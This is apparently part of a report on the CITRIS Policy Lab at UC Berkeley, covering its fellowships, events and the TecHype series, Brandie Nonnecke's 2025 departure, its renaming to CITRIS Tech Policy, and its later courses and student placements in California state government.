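The Human Rights by Design fellowships were the smallest of these programs. In 2020 the CITRIS Policy Lab and Taraaz offered two awards of $1,000 each to graduate students at any University of California campus. Applicants sent a one-page proposal, a CV and two work samples. Finalists presented their ideas and answered questions for 20 to 30 minutes. The fellows also received advice from the program's directors over six months.

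The CITRIS Policy Lab's *Announcing the 2021 Technology and Human Rights Fellows* names two fellows. Brie McLemore, a doctoral student, planned a guide for city officials on "smart" streetlights and other technology that can double as surveillance. She wanted to interview activists and officials in Oakland, where a privacy commission oversees police technology. Ifejesu Ogunleye, a master's student and former corporate lawyer in Nigeria, studied how AI could help that country's economy. Both published white papers, according to CITRIS's *Inaugural Human Rights By Design fellows publish white papers*. Ogunleye's paper on Nigeria, written on a $1,000 fellowship, is one of the few publications CITRIS lists for the lab. CITRIS called the two the first cohort but did not mention another in its policy news through March 2024.

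Our Better Web was a Berkeley initiative on disinformation, child safety and other online harms. Its leaders included the deans of law and journalism and Janet Napolitano, who had been US Secretary of Homeland Security and president of the University of California. CITRIS's *Our Better Web initiative launches at UC Berkeley* describes how the initiative started small in April 2022 and followed with a first set of projects before that year's midterm elections. One project looked at how common deceptive, discriminatory and exploitative content was online, and others assessed laws and the platforms' own moderation.

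The CITRIS Policy Lab was one of several partners in the *Our Better Web* initiative and maintained the Section 230 database with the others. The initiative has prominent leaders but lists just two student researchers. It also helped develop a journalism course whose students produced audio stories on Section 230, including segments for National Public Radio. The course's two instructors, both journalists, had editorial authority over the stories, which was sensible because the initiative's leaders had taken public positions on the law.

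In January 2023 CITRIS announced that the lab was launching the Artificial Intelligence, Platforms, and Society Project with the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology. The project was meant to provide a forum for students, academics and technology companies, and to help attorneys understand AI. Nonnecke led it with Tejas Narechania, a Berkeley law professor. Her biography in the CITRIS Policy Lab's *TecHype* lists her leadership of the project under her position as a co-director of the law center, which suggests that the project belonged at least as much to the law center as to the lab.

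The tech policy fellows belonged to the Tech Policy Initiative, a collaboration between the lab and the Goldman School. Nonnecke directed the initiative as a research professor at the school. The first call for fellows, which fundsforNGOs reposted, offered unpaid, mostly remote places to up to six scholars, journalists and practitioners for six to 12 months. CITRIS's *Policy Lab announces new cohort of tech policy fellows* lists 25 people for 2024–25, working on subjects from content moderation to AI in public services.

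We can infer little about the lab's income from this rapid growth because the fellowship was still unpaid. CITRIS Policy Lab's *Tech Policy Fellowship Application* offered a Berkeley email address, mentoring and help with writing op-eds. Fellows had to attend online meetings every two weeks, travel to two events and publish a paper. These terms favored people who already had an income. Fellows also had to be willing to meet donors, so the program was partly a way to help Berkeley raise money.

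TecHype, a video and podcast series, was closer to being the lab's own. CITRIS's *TecHype video series debunks emerging tech* presents it as a lab production with Nonnecke as host, though the Goldman School co-produced it. UCTV's *Debunking Deepfakes* (2023) dates the first episode, a 28-minute interview with Farid about deepfakes, to September 5, 2023. Later guests included Stuart Russell, Nonnecke's co-chair on the university's AI working group, and Rosie Campbell of OpenAI, who discussed the benefits and risks of her company's ChatGPT. The series also included short policy explainers, such as one on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

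The first UC Berkeley Tech Policy Summit took place on March 7, 2024, and sold out. CITRIS's *Inaugural Tech Policy Summit addresses AI governance, ethical tech* describes a day of panels and talks, after which Nonnecke presented awards for responsible technology. The first tech policy fellows led an activity for the audience, according to CITRIS's *UC Berkeley Tech Policy Summit*. The lab was a host, and the AI Policy Hub, a program it helped run, was one of the co-sponsors.

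Later that year, CITRIS's *Shaping Technology Policy* featured the summit, the Hub and TecHype, and profiled Nonnecke. In it, Napolitano praised Nonnecke for putting technology "into a societal context". Napolitano knew Nonnecke's work well, but she wasn't an outside judge of it because both were leaders of Our Better Web.

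## The 2025 change of director and name, and the work since

Brandie Nonnecke left the CITRIS Policy Lab in 2025, after more than six years as its director. Camille Crittenden, the lab's co-founder, took over, and CITRIS renamed the program CITRIS Tech Policy. Most of the work CITRIS has announced for the program since then has been teaching students, holding public events and placing students in California's state government.

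### How the change happened

In February 2025, Robert Rivas, the speaker of the State Assembly, appointed Nonnecke to the five-member board of the California Privacy Protection Agency. CITRIS's *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*, posted on February 4, mentioned no plan for her to leave the lab.

She then moved to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies for policy on AI and other new technologies. Former congressman Brad Carson and tech entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded it in late 2023, according to its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. Tech Policy Press gives her title at the nonprofit as Senior Director of Policy and describes her posts at Berkeley's law and public policy schools in the past tense, so she seems to have left the university as well as the lab.

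Her start date at the nonprofit isn't public, but she was probably working there by late July 2025, when the White House released its AI Action Plan. The best evidence is an article on her staff page, which she wrote about the plan the week it came out.

Nonnecke served on the privacy board for about a year at most. A transcript from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025), which now calls itself CalPrivacy, lists her as a member at the meeting of September 26. CalPrivacy's *Assembly Speaker’s Office Appoints Nicole Ozer to the CPPA Board* (2026), dated January 12, announced Ozer as her replacement, though CalPrivacy elsewhere dates the appointment to December 2025. Smalley, in *California privacy agency appoints surveillance expert to board*, called Nonnecke the "outgoing" member and gave no reason for the change.

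The date of the new name is also approximate. CITRIS still wrote "Policy Lab" in a headline on March 26, 2025, and was using "CITRIS Tech Policy initiative" by August 8. Nonnecke probably left in the same few months, but it is unclear which change came first. CITRIS does not appear to have published a reason for the new name, though it explains on the program's page that it launched the lab in 2018 "in recognition of the increasing role policy plays in technology".

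CITRIS was just as quiet about Crittenden's appointment, posting nothing in its policy news about Nonnecke's departure or her successor. Crittenden is also executive director of the whole institute, whereas in 2018 CITRIS had advertised the lab's directorship as a separate job. The arrangement gives the program a director who can call on the institute's staff and contacts, but it leaves her much less time for her own research.

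### Comparing the program before and after

| | CITRIS Policy Lab, to early 2025 | CITRIS Tech Policy, since mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Research, education and "thought leadership" on how regulation can promote innovation | Almost word for word the same |
| Research areas | Seven, from computational propaganda to the environment | The same seven |
| Leadership | Nonnecke, with a Faculty Advisory Board | Crittenden, the only person named on the program's page |
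| Main activities | Reports, press comment, the AI Policy Hub, fellowships for practitioners, TecHype, the Tech Policy Summit | Graduate courses, paid student placements in state departments, the summit and other public events |

The bottom row shows the change in the program, and the institute's own news gives a rough measure of its size. CITRIS posted 14 items about the program between April 2024 and May 2025. Seven named Nonnecke in the headline or summary, usually because she had spoken to a journalist, won an award or helped write something. None of the ten items posted between August 2025 and July 2026 announced a new report. Nine were about courses, events or student fellowships, and the tenth was the tribute to the AI Policy Hub.

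News items are a crude measure because they depend on what a communications office chooses to publicize, and an institute that has lost its most quoted policy expert will have fewer quotes to share. Press comment also hasn't stopped completely, as Crittenden discussed AI safeguards with CBS News in September 2026, according to CITRIS's *News*. But CITRIS's list of publications includes only one item from after the renaming, so the shift away from research is probably real.

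There has also been little public sign of several programs that Nonnecke ran. CITRIS has announced no tech policy fellows since the 2024–25 group, and Tech Policy Press describes her as the former host of TecHype. The 2024–25 fellows appeared at Berkeley in October 2025 at UC Berkeley Tech Policy Week's *Tech Policy Fellows Reception*, where the Goldman School of Public Policy and CITRIS were credited as their hosts.

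### The Tech Policy Design course

The first large project under the new name was a short course for graduate students, "Tech Policy Design: Platform Governance for an AI-Driven World". CITRIS announced it in August 2025 and invited applications from all four of its campuses. The course met nine times from October to February, and each student received $1,000 toward travel and other costs. David Evan Harris, an affiliated scholar at the lab, was the lead instructor.

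Students studied content moderation, algorithmic transparency and new regulation, then worked in teams on policy proposals. Three outside organizations coached them: the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), Omidyar Network and TechEquity. The proposals covered online safety, worker monitoring and prices set by algorithms.

The course ended in Sacramento on February 3, 2026. According to CITRIS, the students first heard from State Assembly members Josh Lowenthal and Chris Ward, then presented their proposals to three legislative staff members. Two were from the committees that handle privacy bills, and one was from the Assembly's appropriations committee, which considers what bills would cost. The staff commented on whether each idea was relevant and feasible. Such feedback can reveal that a proposal duplicates an existing law or would cost too much to pass.

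CITRIS didn't publish the number of students, but its group photograph shows about 30 people, including advisers and panelists, so the class was probably smaller. Several students told CITRIS that the course had made them more likely to seek a career in public service. CITRIS didn't report any bill or amendment that came out of the proposals.

Harris described the partners as advocacy organizations, and none of the three represents technology companies. Crittenden said the course had paid attention to "lobbying strategies of the tech industry", which again treats the industry as a subject of study. The course leaned away from business, despite the institute's ties to industry. Students who want to regulate platforms would still benefit from hearing the companies' best objections, and it isn't clear how much of this they heard.

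CITRIS expected to repeat the short course in fall 2026, but in July of that year it announced a graduate course in Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences, "Engineering Responsible Systems: Platform Governance, AI, and Global Technology Policy". Crittenden and Harris lead the course, which takes up to 30 students from engineering, law, public policy and the social sciences. It has much in common with the short course but is more technical and more international. Students compare AI with aviation and other transport, where regulators have long experience of certifying dangerous machines, and one assignment asks them to propose a way of certifying high-risk AI systems. Crittenden's reason for teaching this to engineers was that they "are now building the systems that govern everyday life".

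Under Nonnecke, the lab connected engineering with policy mostly by bringing experts together. The new course teaches policy within an engineering department, so it could reach students who would never apply for a policy fellowship.

### Tech Policy Week and later events

Berkeley held its first Tech Policy Week from October 20 to 23, 2025, with CITRIS as one of the hosts. The program included sessions on creative work in the digital age and on risk thresholds for AI, according to UC Berkeley Tech Policy Week. The main event was the Tech Policy Summit on the last day, which had the same three hosts as the first summit in March 2024. CITRIS later mistakenly called the October summit "inaugural."

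Most of the named speakers at the summit came from state politics. CITRIS's *Summit caps UC Berkeley’s first Tech Policy Week* lists addresses by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who spoke about protecting children online and the environmental impact of data centers, and by State Senator Tom Umberg. Randi Michel, Governor Gavin Newsom's senior adviser for technology, spoke about how state agencies were using new tools.

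Michel returned on December 8 for "Data, Democracy and Design", a free afternoon symposium that CITRIS Tech Policy organized in its Berkeley building. In CITRIS's *Shaping the future of tech policy*, she argued that safety rules for AI "should be based on facts, not fear". Students presented research posters, and two panels followed. Hany Farid and other professors discussed technical ways to hold AI systems accountable, such as auditing algorithms and detecting deepfakes.

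The other panel was about how donors and campaigners can influence technology policy. It included Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which had funded the AI Policy Hub, and speakers from CITED and Omidyar Network, which were coaching the short course's students at the time. California Common Cause, an advocacy group, sponsored the reception, according to CITRIS's *Data, Democracy and Design*. Relying on the same few organizations for panels and coaching is efficient for a program with a small staff, but it also narrows the range of views students hear.

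The fall 2026 events continued the focus on Sacramento. CITRIS scheduled a public review of the legislative session with Bauer-Kahan for November 4 and a conversation on AI safety and catastrophic risk for December 8. In October it also advertised a practical guide for Berkeley staff and students on dealing with federal and state government, with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The lab's partnership with that center has therefore continued after the end of the AI Policy Hub.

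### Students in state departments

The CITRIS Responsible Technology Fellows program pays students to work part-time for the state. Undergraduates and graduate students from the four CITRIS campuses can apply. Applications for the first round, described in CITRIS's *Apply now*, closed on October 24, 2025. Staff from the California Department of Technology, which runs much of the state government's computing, interviewed the candidates in November. Fellows worked about ten hours a week from January to May 2026, for $25 an hour. They worked mostly from home and met twice in Sacramento.

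At that rate a fellow would earn roughly $5,000 over 20 weeks. The lab's earlier tech policy fellowship was unpaid. At the December symposium, Vera Zakem, the state's chief technology innovation officer, said that departments would take 20 fellows. Together the fellows would work about as many hours as five full-time employees.

CITRIS's *Shaping California's Digital Future* describes how fellows joined teams at the technology department and other state agencies, where they helped with data services, cybersecurity, responsible AI and digital identity. They also attended workshops on skills such as project management. On May 21, 2026, fellows, mentors and state officials met in Sacramento for a final showcase. The mentors praised the fellows' contribution, but CITRIS named no tool, report or other finished product, and it didn't confirm that all 20 places were filled. It is hard to know from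 this whether the fellows improved any public service or mainly gained experience.

The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts* (2025) confirms that the program exists. It names CITRIS as a partner in the fellowships and mentions a parallel program with an ethics center at Stanford. The governor's office presented both as ways to train future leaders in the public sector's use of AI. The same announcement introduced Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees. Newsom's office isn't a neutral judge of the fellowship's value, since the money came from the governor's budget.

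The lab had worked with the technology department before. In July 2020 the CITRIS Policy Lab (2020) and the AI Security Initiative began a year-long project to study AI tools in state departments, including the Department of Motor Vehicles, and to recommend how the state should buy and monitor them. They planned to finish with a public report, though CITRIS's incomplete list of publications doesn't include one. In that project the lab's researchers set out to assess the state's use of AI from outside, while the 2026 fellows worked inside the state's own teams on projects the state had chosen.

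This gives students a realistic view of government, and the state gets inexpensive technical help, but the program may lose some independence. Chris Given, the state's chief information officer, attended the showcase and, according to CITRIS, has joined the institute's advisory board. A program that relies on a department for placements and money has a reason to soften its criticism if that department buys a bad AI system. There is no sign that this has happened.

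At the showcase, Crittenden said CITRIS hoped "to secure additional support" so that the program could grow. On October 28, 2026, CITRIS invited applications for 2026–27, so the fellowship has continued for at least a second round.

### New posts in 2026

On August 25, 2026, CITRIS advertised for a Program Manager for Tech Policy & Workforce Development. According to CITRIS's *We’re hiring*, the manager would work with government, industry and others to build programs that connect research on new technology with "public policy and workforce needs". CITRIS had kept policy and workforce issues separate in its 2019 plan, which gave the future of work its own program. Combining them fits a program that now spends much of its effort preparing students for public sector jobs.

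CITRIS had not announced a hire by November 19. It announced a new managing director for CITRIS Health in October, but that job is more senior, so CITRIS may have filled this one without announcing it.

On October 5, CITRIS began a second search, which could matter more, by calling for nominations for a faculty director to lead the Tech Policy initiative. In late November, it still listed Crittenden as director. If CITRIS fills both posts, a professor will lead the program and a manager will run it day to day, close to the arrangement the institute planned in 2018. A professor with a research program could also lead to more published work, which has been scarce since Nonnecke left.
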